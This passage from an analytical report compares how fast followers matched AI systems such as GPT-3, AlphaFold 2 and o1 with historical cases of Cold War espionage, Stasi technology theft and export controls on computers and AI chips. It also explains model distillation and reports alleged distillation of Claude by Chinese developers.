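According to the study, Meta's project took only 78 days of that time, with a core team of 11 people, and OpenAI's took 92 days with 25 people. Dividing the 23-month lag by OpenAI's 92 days gives a relative lag of about 7.6, compared with 1.4 for the Soviet atomic bomb. The GPT-3 figure is higher because, for most of those 23 months, Meta either had not started its copy or had finished it without publishing, not because GPT-3 was harder to copy than the bomb.

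Missing information doesn't explain the delay either. The study estimated that if OpenAI had published its training code, Meta would have finished only about two weeks sooner. EleutherAI, a volunteer group with less experience and fewer people, would have saved about two months on its smaller model, GPT-NeoX-20B. Money was a more serious barrier for volunteers, since the study put Meta's computing costs at about $6 million, including trial runs. For a company as rich as Meta, however, the timing seems to have depended mainly on when it decided a copy was worth making.

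### Images, proteins and reasoning

The followers were much faster with three later systems, partly because they had already started their own work. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions, on 6 April 2022. Stable Diffusion, which did much the same, was released for anyone to download on 22 August. No agreed test showed that the two were equal, and people judged them largely by looking at the pictures. Stable Diffusion's creators built on a method that researchers in Munich had published in December 2021, used a public collection of captioned images, and included a text-reading component that OpenAI had released in 2021, so they did not have to reconstruct DALL-E 2. DALL-E 2 still had a waiting list when Stable Diffusion appeared, so many people could download the open-weight model before they could use the closed one.

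AlphaFold 2 is the best case for showing how much a demonstration alone helps followers, because they knew little beyond what the demonstration showed. DeepMind's system predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. It won an international prediction contest by a wide margin on 30 November 2020. Within about seven months, a small academic team led from the University of Washington produced its own version, RoseTTAFold.

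According to Epoch AI, the academic team that built RoseTTAFold knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design. DeepMind had revealed that its network predicted a structure directly from groups of related protein sequences, that it used attention (a technique for working out which parts of the input bear on each other), and that its final stage handled rotated molecules consistently. It had not yet revealed the network's exact arrangement, how it scored errors during training or several other training methods. RoseTTAFold averaged 80.3 per cent on a measure of how closely predicted structures match real ones, while AlphaFold 2 averaged 90.2 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that the academic team used about half as much computing as DeepMind. On 15 July 2021, when both groups' papers came out, DeepMind also published AlphaFold 2's code and made its weights available for non-commercial use, so few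 people had to wait for another team to close the remaining gap.

The lag behind OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, doubles if the follower has to match it fully. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. It said the model had learned to reason by trial and error, with rewards for success, and gave better answers when it had more time to think. But it withheld the details and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek released R1, with its weights and a description of the training, on 20 January 2025. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 did about as well as o1 in mathematics. Cloutier and colleagues combined several benchmarks from that period into one score and found R1 still 12.1 points behind. An updated R1 closed that gap in late May, eight and a half months after o1's preview.

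DeepSeek could draw on more than OpenAI's announcement. Cloutier and colleagues note that by mid-2024 every major AI company was publishing research on letting models compute for longer before they answer. OpenAI also alleged that DeepSeek had used distillation, training on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

The median lag for these four systems, measured to the first open-weight or academic follower, is about six months if R1 counts as a match for o1 and about eight months if only the updated R1 does. The equivalent medians were 15 to 37 months for the state races and at least 59 months for manufactured technologies. The AI figure is a weak basis for a forecast because it comes from only four copies, all of them famous.

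### Why proof that something works shortens the search

A demonstration changes how long a follower is willing to keep trying. Suppose there are eight plausible ways to build something and each takes three months to test. If a team knows that exactly one works, it will need 4.5 attempts on average, or 13.5 months. It also has good reason to persist, because after four failures the next attempt has a one-in-four chance of success.

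A team without that knowledge might start out thinking there was an even chance that none of the eight methods would work. After four failures, it should put the chance that any of the remaining four works at one in three, and the chance that the next one works at one in twelve. Many managers would stop the project at that point, and some would never have started it.

The leader's announcement may also rule out some of the methods. If it leaves only two of the eight, the average search falls from 13.5 months to 4.5. DeepMind's outline helped the RoseTTAFold team in this way.

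Ellis's tables established that encryption without a shared secret was logically possible, which was enough to start a search at GCHQ. The tables did not show that a practical method existed, and Ellis recalls that he and his colleagues might have been "trying to break some subtle law of mathematics". They worked under that uncertainty for almost four years. Once Cocks had a practical method, Williamson produced a different one within two months, though this is a single example and could easily be a coincidence.

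The effect may be very strong when a follower already has the staff and equipment. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the basic method behind reasoning models about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. Even if the rumour is true, two weeks understates the real lag, because OpenAI had probably finished o1 before announcing it. It is also hard to tell how much of the speed came from the announcement rather than from work already under way.

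A company that uses a breakthrough only in its own laboratories hides both the method and the proof that one exists. Rivals then have to decide whether to search without knowing that there is a method to find, as Diffie and Hellman did. The relevant precedents for such a secret are the lags for ciphers, which ranged from three to sixteen years, though they come from a small field that moved far more slowly than AI does now. An internal AI breakthrough would also be harder to hide than a cipher, because rivals would see its effects in the company's next products.

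## Espionage and distillation

The imitators in Mansfield's studies copied by legal means and still needed about 70 per cent as much time as the inventors. A follower that steals should be faster, because spies can supply details it would otherwise have to work out. Most of the evidence on how much time stealing saves comes from the Cold War. AI developers also have a method that Cold War spies hardly used, which is to train their own model on the answers of a rival's model.

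### What the atomic spies passed on

The most important Soviet source inside the wartime atomic project was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team. According to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a staff study for the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, Fuchs worked in New York in 1944 on gaseous diffusion, a way of enriching uranium, and then spent almost two years at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. David Greenglass, an army machinist there, handed over sketches of moulds for the bomb's explosive charges. Allan Nunn May, a British physicist in Canada, supplied uranium samples and a general report. The committee also counted Bruno Pontecorvo, a reactor expert who fled east in 1950, among the spies, though it had no proof that he had spied before then. Another Los Alamos spy, the engineer Oscar Seborer, escaped historians' notice for 70 years, according to The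 Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

Fuchs's information about plutonium mattered most for the first Soviet bomb. The historian David Holloway explains in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* that Soviet physicists had no plutonium to experiment on, so they did not know how readily it splits spontaneously, which affects how a bomb has to work. Fuchs told them. He also described the American plutonium bomb in some detail, and the Soviet physicists copied it because they were under pressure to be quick.

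Stolen information doesn't help until someone acts on it. Brow points out that states spy partly to learn of a new weapon before its first use. The Soviet Union got such a warning in October 1941, when it obtained a secret British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. But the German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Kurchatov didn't see the report until about a year later.

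### How many months the spies saved

The congressional committee thought the spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. Georgy Flerov, a physicist who worked on the Soviet bomb, put the saving at one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years. Holloway thought the secrets saved "months or even years", according to a summary by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). The actual lag was 49 months. If the spies saved 12 to 24 months, the lag without them would have been 61 to 73 months, so espionage shortened it by a fifth to a third.

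The estimates differ partly because they assume different bottlenecks. The committee reasoned from American experience. The United States had built three uranium plants, each using a different process, and after the war relied almost entirely on gaseous diffusion, so Fuchs could have spared the Soviet Union two expensive mistakes. But Holloway says the Soviet Union had no highly enriched uranium until 1951, two years after its first test.

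The Soviet bomb project's worst problem was finding ore. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where its uranium would come from. By 1951 the project employed over 600,000 people, about half of them in prospecting and mining. Kurchatov estimated that 100 tons of uranium oxide found in Germany had saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Some estimates say all the spies together saved the same amount of time. Later, trouble with plutonium production shut down a reactor for a year.

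A bomb needs both a design and plutonium, and a country can work on the two at once, so

time to first test = the longer of design time and plutonium time

Suppose producing the plutonium for a bomb takes four years. A stolen design saves nothing if physicists could have designed the bomb in three years without help, but it saves 18 months if they would have needed five and a half years. How much time espionage actually saved the Soviet Union depends on how long its physicists would have taken alone, which nobody can observe, and on how much the spies also helped with reactors.

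The witnesses also had an incomplete view, because Kurchatov could not reveal his sources and many of his colleagues believed that some other Soviet group had done the work. He gained a reputation for scientific intuition that rested partly on stolen papers. Flerov may therefore have honestly underestimated how much the intelligence had helped. Kurchatov, who had read the material, wrote that it let his team bypass "many very labor-intensive phases" of the problem.

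### A copied bomber and a list of requests

Soviet engineers copied the American B-29 bomber from actual aircraft, not just documents. Three B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East in 1944, and in June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to reproduce them. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, 23 months after the order. Boeing's original had first flown in September 1942, 25 months after the contract for prototypes.

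The Soviet Union was therefore only slightly faster than the inventor, even with complete aircraft to take apart. Its factories had to learn to make unfamiliar materials and instruments, and to work with parts measured in inches. The total lag was 56 months, including 33 before Stalin gave the order. Copying probably saved some time, since Tupolev's own bomber design might have taken longer, but the two development times suggest that manufacturing limited the savings.

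By the 1970s the Soviet Union was collecting Western technology systematically. The CIA described the system in a 1985 report, *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*. Soviet defence ministries submitted requests, a central commission ranked them, and the intelligence services and trade organisations gathered tens of thousands of pieces of equipment and hundreds of thousands of documents. According to the CIA, Soviet officials believed that papers on the American F-18 fighter had saved their aviation and radar industries about five years of development.

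Five years is more than any estimate for the atomic bomb, but it may be too high. The officials who had requested the papers had good reason to praise them, and the CIA was warning Western governments about the losses. Saving time on one component also does not finish the whole aircraft that much sooner if another part takes longer.

### East Germany's stolen secrets

The best measurement comes from East Germany, whose secret police, the Stasi, kept a database of what its informants sent from the West. Glitz and Meyersson (2017), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, a working paper, analysed all 189,725 items from 1970 to 1989. They used the keywords attached to each item to assign it to one or more of 16 industries. For each industry they also calculated total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used, in both Germanies. The log gap is the logarithm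 of West German productivity divided by East German productivity. They then estimated

change in log gap over three years = *β* × (items received ÷ East German output) + *γ* × patent gap + *δ* × current log gap + industry effect + year effect

A negative *β* means the gap narrowed more in industries where spies had sent more information. Glitz and Meyersson published a revised version in 2020. ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022) gives the revised version's main estimate, which is that one standard deviation more stolen information narrowed the gap by 7.3 percentage points.

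The Stasi might have sent its spies to industries that were going to catch up anyway. To check, Glitz and Meyersson used only the flow of information they could predict from informants already active in 1970. In a second check, they used the drop in information when productive informants stopped reporting. Both methods gave larger effects than the simple estimate, though not significantly so. They also found that East German spying did not appear to narrow the gap between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, which had not received the secrets.

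In the published version of their study, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) concluded that without espionage, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. If productivity grows by 2 per cent a year, that is about seven years' growth, gained over two decades of spying. The 2017 version implied a difference of only about 6 per cent, or three years' growth, so the result depends heavily on the estimation method. Even with the espionage, West Germany was still almost three times as productive in 1989.

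A few items produced most of the benefit. Only 2.8 per cent of the items the Stasi graded received its "very valuable" rating, and these had by far the largest effect per item. Industries already close to the West German level gained most, while the quarter furthest behind showed no clear gain. This supports Gilli and Gilli's point that a follower needs skills and industry of its own to use what it steals.

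In electronics, the fast-moving industry that the spies targeted most, stealing kept East Germany from falling even further behind but did not let it catch up. West German productivity was 376 per cent higher than East German productivity in 1972 and 416 per cent higher in 1989. In the 2017 simulation, the 1989 gap without espionage was 562 per cent.

### The cost to a follower's own research

Stealing may speed up copying while weakening the follower's ability to invent. The historian Kristie Macrakis, who studied the Stasi's files, judged its technical espionage a failure because secrecy clashed with the openness science needs and because the state put more and more resources into stealing instead of research. Glitz and Meyersson found some support for her view, as East German industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents.

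A rough estimate from their simulation is that the loss of East Germany's own research cancelled about a quarter of the benefit of espionage. Without espionage, the log gap in 1989 would have been about 0.083 wider if East Germany had done no extra research of its own, but only 0.061 wider if its patenting had recovered. Patents are an imperfect measure of research, since engineers who build a stolen design have little to patent however hard they work. On this evidence, theft weakens a follower's research, but over twenty years it still helped East Germany more than it hurt.

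Theft can also narrow a gap by damaging the leader. In *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, Kao and Tadepalli (2026) compiled 164 publicly disclosed incidents of espionage against American firms. The victims' revenue and research spending fell by roughly 40 per cent within five years, while firms that spies targeted unsuccessfully had no such fall. China was the beneficiary in 80 per cent of cases, but Kao and Tadepalli found no evidence that its share of export markets rose as a result.

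The revenue losses fell mainly on industries that spent relatively little on research and whose important technology was already well established. Frontier AI developers spend heavily on research, and their technology is still changing quickly. A stolen method may be out of date within a year, and a developer that keeps inventing loses less from theft.

### Research secrets, weights and outputs

A follower can take research secrets, weights or outputs from an AI developer. Research secrets, such as training methods and chip designs, help the follower build its own models, but it still needs the staff and computing power to use them. Weights are the finished model and work as soon as someone loads them onto suitable machines. Outputs are the answers the developer sells to its customers.

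In the best-documented criminal case, Google engineer Linwei Ding took thousands of pages of research secrets about the company's AI chips and the systems that join them into supercomputers, while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. A San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The verdict did not establish how much time the theft saved anyone. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had also obtained secrets from OpenAI in 2023 by reading employees' internal discussions of its technology, but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models.

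The best-known losses of model weights were leaks by people who already had access. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked this way in 2023, and in January 2024 Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its older models. There is no well-documented public case of a state or rival company stealing a frontier model's weights. This is only weak evidence that none has done so, because the developer might not notice a theft and the thief would have strong reasons to hide it. Stolen weights would eliminate the thief's own lag behind that model, but they would shorten the open-weight lag only if the thief published them.

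### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The developer first collects many questions or tasks in the areas it wants to improve. The teacher answers them, ideally with its reasoning written out. The developer then checks the answers, for example by running the teacher's code to see whether it works, and discards the bad ones.

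Next comes the training. The student reads a question and the start of the teacher's answer, and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. If it gave the teacher's actual next token a probability *p*, its error is

error = −ln *p*

A probability of 0.1 gives an error of 2.3, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.7. The training program adjusts the student's weights slightly to reduce the error, then repeats this for billions of tokens. The student becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written, including on questions the teacher never answered for it.

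Epoch AI considers "distillation" an inaccurate name for this. In the original technique, the student model learns from the probabilities the teacher model assigns to every possible token, which contain more information than the single token the teacher outputs. Anyone with the teacher's weights can calculate these probabilities, so stolen weights would also be better for training a student than purchased answers.

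A teacher model can also grade the student model's attempts and write new tasks for it to practise on. The grades can then serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error.

Distillation is often legitimate. AI companies regularly use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

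In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of extracting abilities from its Claude models in breach of its terms (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). The company counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges alleged | Main abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools |
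| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tools, coding, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive queries |

Anthropic said it had detected MiniMax's campaign before the resulting model came out. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If so, a follower can start learning from a new model almost as soon as customers can use it.

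The three companies allegedly collected very different amounts of data. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. It also estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into another model. If the other companies' exchanges had the same average length, Moonshot would have collected about 26 billion tokens, but DeepSeek only a little over 1 billion. DeepSeek could still have gained from using Claude as a grader, but the amount it allegedly collected looks too small to explain much of its progress.

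Anthropic published its totals and described the kinds of evidence behind them, but did not release the underlying records. It competes with these companies and supports export controls against China, so it has an interest in the conclusion that their progress depends on its models. In its September 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek had already responded to a similar accusation from OpenAI. It denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs, but said that web pages in its training data contained some.

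On 22 July 2026, days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, President Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. He gave no evidence that Fable's outputs had been used to train Kimi K3, according to *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026).

Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied sarcastically on X that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable became public on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) also quotes AI experts who called the accusation "political" and "reckless" and noted that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs. The copyright objection is relevant to whether distillation is theft, but distillation could save time either way.

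Xian's argument is only partly convincing. Anthropic announced Fable 5 on 9 June, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, so the interval was about five weeks. That is still too short to train a model of Kimi K3's size from scratch. But developers can add a teacher model's answers in the last stage of training, which is much shorter, and Moonshot could have used earlier Claude models for months.

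The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers indirect evidence for distillation. In tests by the British and American governments' AI institutes, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent at turning flaws in the Chrome browser into attacks, against 76.2 per cent for the leading American models. It did well on general benchmarks. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests of this kind, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have seen few examples. Distillation could therefore explain the low score, but so could a decision by Moonshot to concentrate on coding and office work. Another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, did even worse.

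### How much distillation saves

Epoch AI weakly concludes, from patchy evidence, that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computing power. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, but other improvements also contributed. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer weights than the models they came from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time.

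The most detailed evidence comes from DeepSeek, which used R1 to train several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models. AIME and MATH consist of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA of difficult science questions. Model size here means the number of weights active for each token.

| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
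| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student is closer to its teacher than the sizes suggest, because R1 uses only some of its 671 billion weights for each token. Small students lose a lot, although the measured loss depends on the test and looks small on MATH. The smallest kept 86 per cent of R1's score on MATH but only 36 per cent on AIME. On GPQA it scored 33.8 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four choices.

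Epoch AI warns that distilled models may be tuned to particular benchmarks and do worse elsewhere. OpenAI's mini models, for instance, are often worse at recalling facts. Distillation also doesn't replace large-scale reinforcement learning, for which a follower needs its own practice tasks and computing power. Epoch AI doubts that distillation can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power, though distillation probably reduces the disadvantage severalfold.

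If a developer's computing power doubles every year, a fourfold saving in computing power is equivalent to two years of growth. The open-weight lag would not fall by two years, however, because the student model can learn only what the teacher model can already do, and its training cannot start until the developer has access to the teacher.

### Earlier products that gave away their skills

Engineers have always taken rivals' products apart, but few past followers could learn much about a product they couldn't open by sending it inputs and studying its outputs. In 1940 American codebreakers worked out the design of Purple, a Japanese cipher machine that none of them had seen, from about a year and a half of intercepted messages, though they could not choose what the machine encrypted. In the 1990s the programmer Andrew Tridgell and others wrote Samba, which lets other computers share files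 with Windows computers, by sending requests of their choice to existing systems and studying the replies.

The closest precedent for distillation is a dispute between Google and Microsoft, whose search engine, Bing, did not catch up with Google's. In December 2010 Google's engineers tested Bing with about 100 nonsense searches, to which they had attached unrelated web pages by hand. Bing later returned the same pages for fewer than ten of the searches. In February 2011 Google accused Microsoft of copying, and Microsoft replied that its customers' clicks were only one of many signals it used.

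In each of these cases the follower recovered a particular mechanism or a set of particular answers. Distillation can transfer more general skills, and the follower doesn't have to understand how the original model works. Almost none of the historical lags involved such a shortcut, which is a reason to expect any AI model on sale to be copied faster than those lags suggest. The lags are a better guide to models that a developer keeps to itself or offers only to selected customers, because a follower can't query those.

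## Export controls and computing power

A follower that trains its model on a rival's answers still needs chips, and a government can try to withhold them. Western governments withheld technology from the Soviet bloc for more than 40 years, and the United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022. Such controls can slow a follower, but they also give it a reason to make its own equipment, so the lag they add is hard to measure.

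### How CoCom worked

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, operated from January 1950 until 1994. Its first members were the United States and six West European countries. Japan and most of the rest of NATO soon joined. The US Office of Technology Assessment described CoCom's methods in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of a 1979 report. CoCom was not based on a treaty and could not punish members, and its decisions had to be unanimous.

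CoCom members kept separate lists for weapons, nuclear materials and dual-use goods such as computers. The dual-use list had three grades. Companies could sell goods in the strictest grade only if CoCom granted an exception, and goods in the middle grade only in limited quantities. For the mildest grade, the exporting country had to monitor how the buyer used the goods. The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and had shrunk to 149 by 1976.

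CoCom rejected only 12 of the 1,380 requests for exceptions in 1974, and 31 of 1,087 in 1977. The United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases. The low refusal rate doesn't show that the controls were weak, because companies had little reason to request exceptions they expected CoCom to reject, and governments often settled awkward cases privately.

CoCom mostly delayed computer exports. *Terms for Soviet access to Western computer technology* (1988), an essay in favour of freer sales, puts the average life of a restriction at five years. By that estimate, a country that bought all its computers legally would have been about five years behind.

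The Soviet Union also bought computers illegally. The West German dealer Richard Mueller reportedly had more than 75 front companies at one point, according to *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, a 1987 study by a US National Academies panel. In 1983 he tried to send the Soviet Union seven large VAX computers, which engineers could use to design chips. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment, but some of it got through.

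In the most serious known breach of export controls, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian state company Kongsberg supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled machine tools in the early 1980s. The tools could make submarine propellers that Soviet milling machines had not been accurate enough to produce. Galeev and Sastry recount in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that the suppliers kept updating the software at the Soviet site until 1984, and that Soviet submarines became quieter. In this case, a lack of equipment had been holding the Soviet Union back, and a single $17 million sale ended the delay.

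### The Soviet computing lag

The first Soviet computer to store its own programs ran in 1951, only a year or two after the first British and American ones, but the gap then widened. *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979) compares when each country first had a computer of each generation. The Soviet Union was six years behind with vacuum tubes, four with transistors and seven with integrated circuits.

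Later estimates of the lag were similar or longer. *Time* reported in the 1970s that Western experts put it at three to ten years, depending on the technology. In 1988 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, estimated five to ten years for many computer technologies (Reppert, *Panel Urges More Flexible Controls On Computer Exports*, Associated Press, 1988). A 1986 CIA report put Soviet semiconductors eight to nine years behind. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, that was more than four doublings, compared with 1.6 for the Chinese 7 nm chips of 2023.

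According to Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, the CIA thought export controls were only "possibly" a cause of the semiconductor gap and put more blame on Soviet production and management. Goodman's *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (1979) also mainly blamed Soviet choices. The Soviet armed forces could have demanded better computers but gave them a low priority. Between 1960 and 1963 IBM built more than 14,000 of its 1400 series computers, while Soviet factories took about 15 years to build perhaps 3,000 of the M-20 and its transistor version. Planners rewarded factories for the number of processors they made, so managers neglected printers, disks and repairs. One institute in Uzbekistan kept its computer in a room without air conditioning, where it overheated and did three hours of work a day instead of the expected fifteen.

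Controls also could not keep some important technology from the Soviet bloc. Goodman saw no effective way to deny the bloc the IBM software that its ES computers ran, because IBM had thousands of customers around the world and several East European countries had bought IBM systems legally.

Other writers give the controls more credit. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* says they played a critical role in the West's victory in the Cold War. Galeev and Sastry think CoCom worked for practical purposes, despite weak enforcement. Merton's best evidence for that view, though indirect, is how hard the Soviet Union lobbied against the controls.

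The record favours Goodman's explanation for computers in general. The embargo list became much shorter after the early 1950s, but the computing lag did not shrink. The most advanced computers, however, stayed on the list throughout. Bryen, a former Pentagon official who worked on export controls, argues that the end of meaningful controls after the Cold War fuelled China's growth but not Russia's, which also fits Goodman's explanation. Access to equipment seems to help a country that can use it well.

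This makes the Soviet case an uncertain guide to China. Withholding equipment adds to a lag only if obtaining equipment is the slowest step, just as a stolen bomb design saved time only if design was slower than plutonium production. In the Soviet Union, bad planning often caused more delay than a lack of equipment. Chinese AI companies have skilled staff and many customers, so a shortage of chips could delay them more than it delayed Soviet computer makers. They are also better able to find substitutes.

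### The Xeon ban and Sunway TaihuLight

China's Tianhe-2 became the world's fastest supercomputer in June 2013, using Intel's Xeon and Xeon Phi chips. In August 2014 the US Department of Commerce told Intel that it needed a licence to supply more of these chips for certain Chinese supercomputers. Intel told The Register (2015) that it applied for a licence and the department refused. American officials believed that China was using the supercomputers for "nuclear explosive activities", according to eWeek's *U.S. Blocks Intel From Supplying Chips for Chinese Supercomputers*.

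Xinhua (2015) reported that Horst Simon, deputy director of the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, predicted the ban would give China more reason to develop its own technology. In June 2016, China's new Sunway TaihuLight took first place in the world ranking. It used Chinese-designed processors and reached 93 petaflops (thousand trillion calculations a second) on the standard test, compared with 34 for Tianhe-2.

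TaihuLight came soon after the ban, but the ban can't have started the project, because a new processor takes several years to design. It may have brought the project more money and attention. China had begun the Sunway line long before, and Fox Business' *The U.S. Government Crushes Intel Corporation's Chinese Supercomputer Chip Sales* reported in 2015 that Chinese chips already powered several supercomputers, including an earlier Sunway machine.

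Tianhe-2's operators had planned to upgrade it with newer Intel chips in 2015, to a theoretical peak of about 100 petaflops. The export ban forced them to use a Chinese accelerator chip instead, and the upgraded machine did not enter the ranking until June 2018. The ban seems to have delayed the upgrade by two to three years, while China still had the fastest computer in the world.

TaihuLight's ranking also overstated its overall performance, because the standard test mainly measures arithmetic speed. On a second test, which depends more on moving data in and out of memory, TaihuLight was initially slower than Tianhe-2.

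### Separating delay from substitution

An export control delays the follower at once, but a substitute may take years to develop. A study that ends early will therefore tend to find only the harm to the follower, and one that starts late may find only the new industry. To separate the two effects, researchers need to compare the controlled firms or technologies with similar ones that were not controlled, over many years.

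Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, found such a comparison. In 2006 the US government proposed to restrict 77 categories of dual-use goods that might help China's armed forces. After a review it dropped 18 of them, and the rule took effect for the other 59 in 2007. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones:

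effect = change among affected firms − change among comparison firms

Affected firms imported 89.5 per cent less of the restricted goods from the United States and 55.4 per cent less from the world as a whole, so other countries did not replace the lost supply. But the affected firms also raised their research spending by 49.1 per cent and their patent applications by 41.3 per cent. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods more than quadrupled their patent applications related to those goods.

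These results show that a control can stimulate research, but not that it shortens a lag. A firm may file many patents while struggling to reproduce something it used to buy. The comparison is imperfect, because officials chose which goods to drop partly by their military value and by whether China could buy them elsewhere. Other controls have had the opposite effect. After the United States placed Chinese firms on its Entity List, which restricts sales to named organisations, those firms produced fewer patents, and the patents were of lower quality.

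A better test would compare how long Chinese products took to match foreign ones in restricted and unrestricted technologies, to see whether the restricted ones took longer. The Tianhe-2 upgrade is one case, but a forecast would need dozens.

### Controls on AI chips since 2022

By 2022 developers were training their largest models on thousands of advanced chips, and the United States and its allies dominated the supply of both the chips and the machines that make them. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes the October 2022 export controls as an attempt to exploit those chokepoints.

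The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it exceeded two thresholds at once. One was the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips, set at 600 gigabytes a second. The other was a processing score of 4,800, where

processing score = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying 312 by 16 gives its score of 4,992. Nvidia responded to the export controls with the A800, which had the same score but was legal to sell to China because it exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. It did the same with its faster H100, selling China a version named the H800. A year later the US government dropped the data-exchange threshold, so the controls covered both chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a score of 2,368. The score doesn't include memory speed, and the H20's memory was faster than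 the H100's, which made it good at running trained models.

| Date | Change in US policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts the A100, the H100 and advanced chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | Restricts the A800 and H800 |
| December 2024 | Restricts the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and more equipment |
| January 2025 | Announces a worldwide licensing system, which a new administration abandons in May |
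| April 2025 | Restricts the H20 |
| July–August 2025 | Allows the H20 again, in return for 15 per cent of the revenue |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Allows licensed sales of the much stronger H200, with the government taking 25 per cent |

The H200 has a processing score of 15,832, almost seven times that of the weakened H20. Within nine months, the United States had gone from blocking the H20 to permitting the H200, whose score is more than three times the original US limit. It continued to block newer Nvidia chips.

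In November 2025 Reuters reported that China had ordered new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips. *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* concludes that the American controls had backfired. The order shows that replacing American chips with domestic ones had become Chinese policy, but it also suggests that the domestic chips were not yet the better choice, since a government has little need to require what buyers would choose anyway.

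### Home-made, smuggled and rented chips

Chinese factories have made progress despite the controls. Earlier restrictions on Huawei and its manufacturer SMIC aimed to stop them making chips more advanced than 10 nm, according to CSIS, yet SMIC made Huawei's 7 nm phone chip in 2023. Producing enough chips has been harder. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Some of China's supply was also made abroad, and Galeev and Sastry note that TSMC may have made millions of restricted chips for Huawei.

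Estimates of chip smuggling are very uncertain. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central figure of 140,000. Court cases give a minimum. In December 2025, American prosecutors described one network that had exported or tried to export Nvidia H100 and H200 chips worth at least $160 million.

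A Chinese developer can also rent chips in another country, which is often legal because the chips never enter China. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that the Shanghai company INF Tech had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's newest chips in an Indonesian data centre. Nobody has published a reliable total for rented computing power, so estimates of the computing power available to Chinese developers may be too low.

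### Ho's argument

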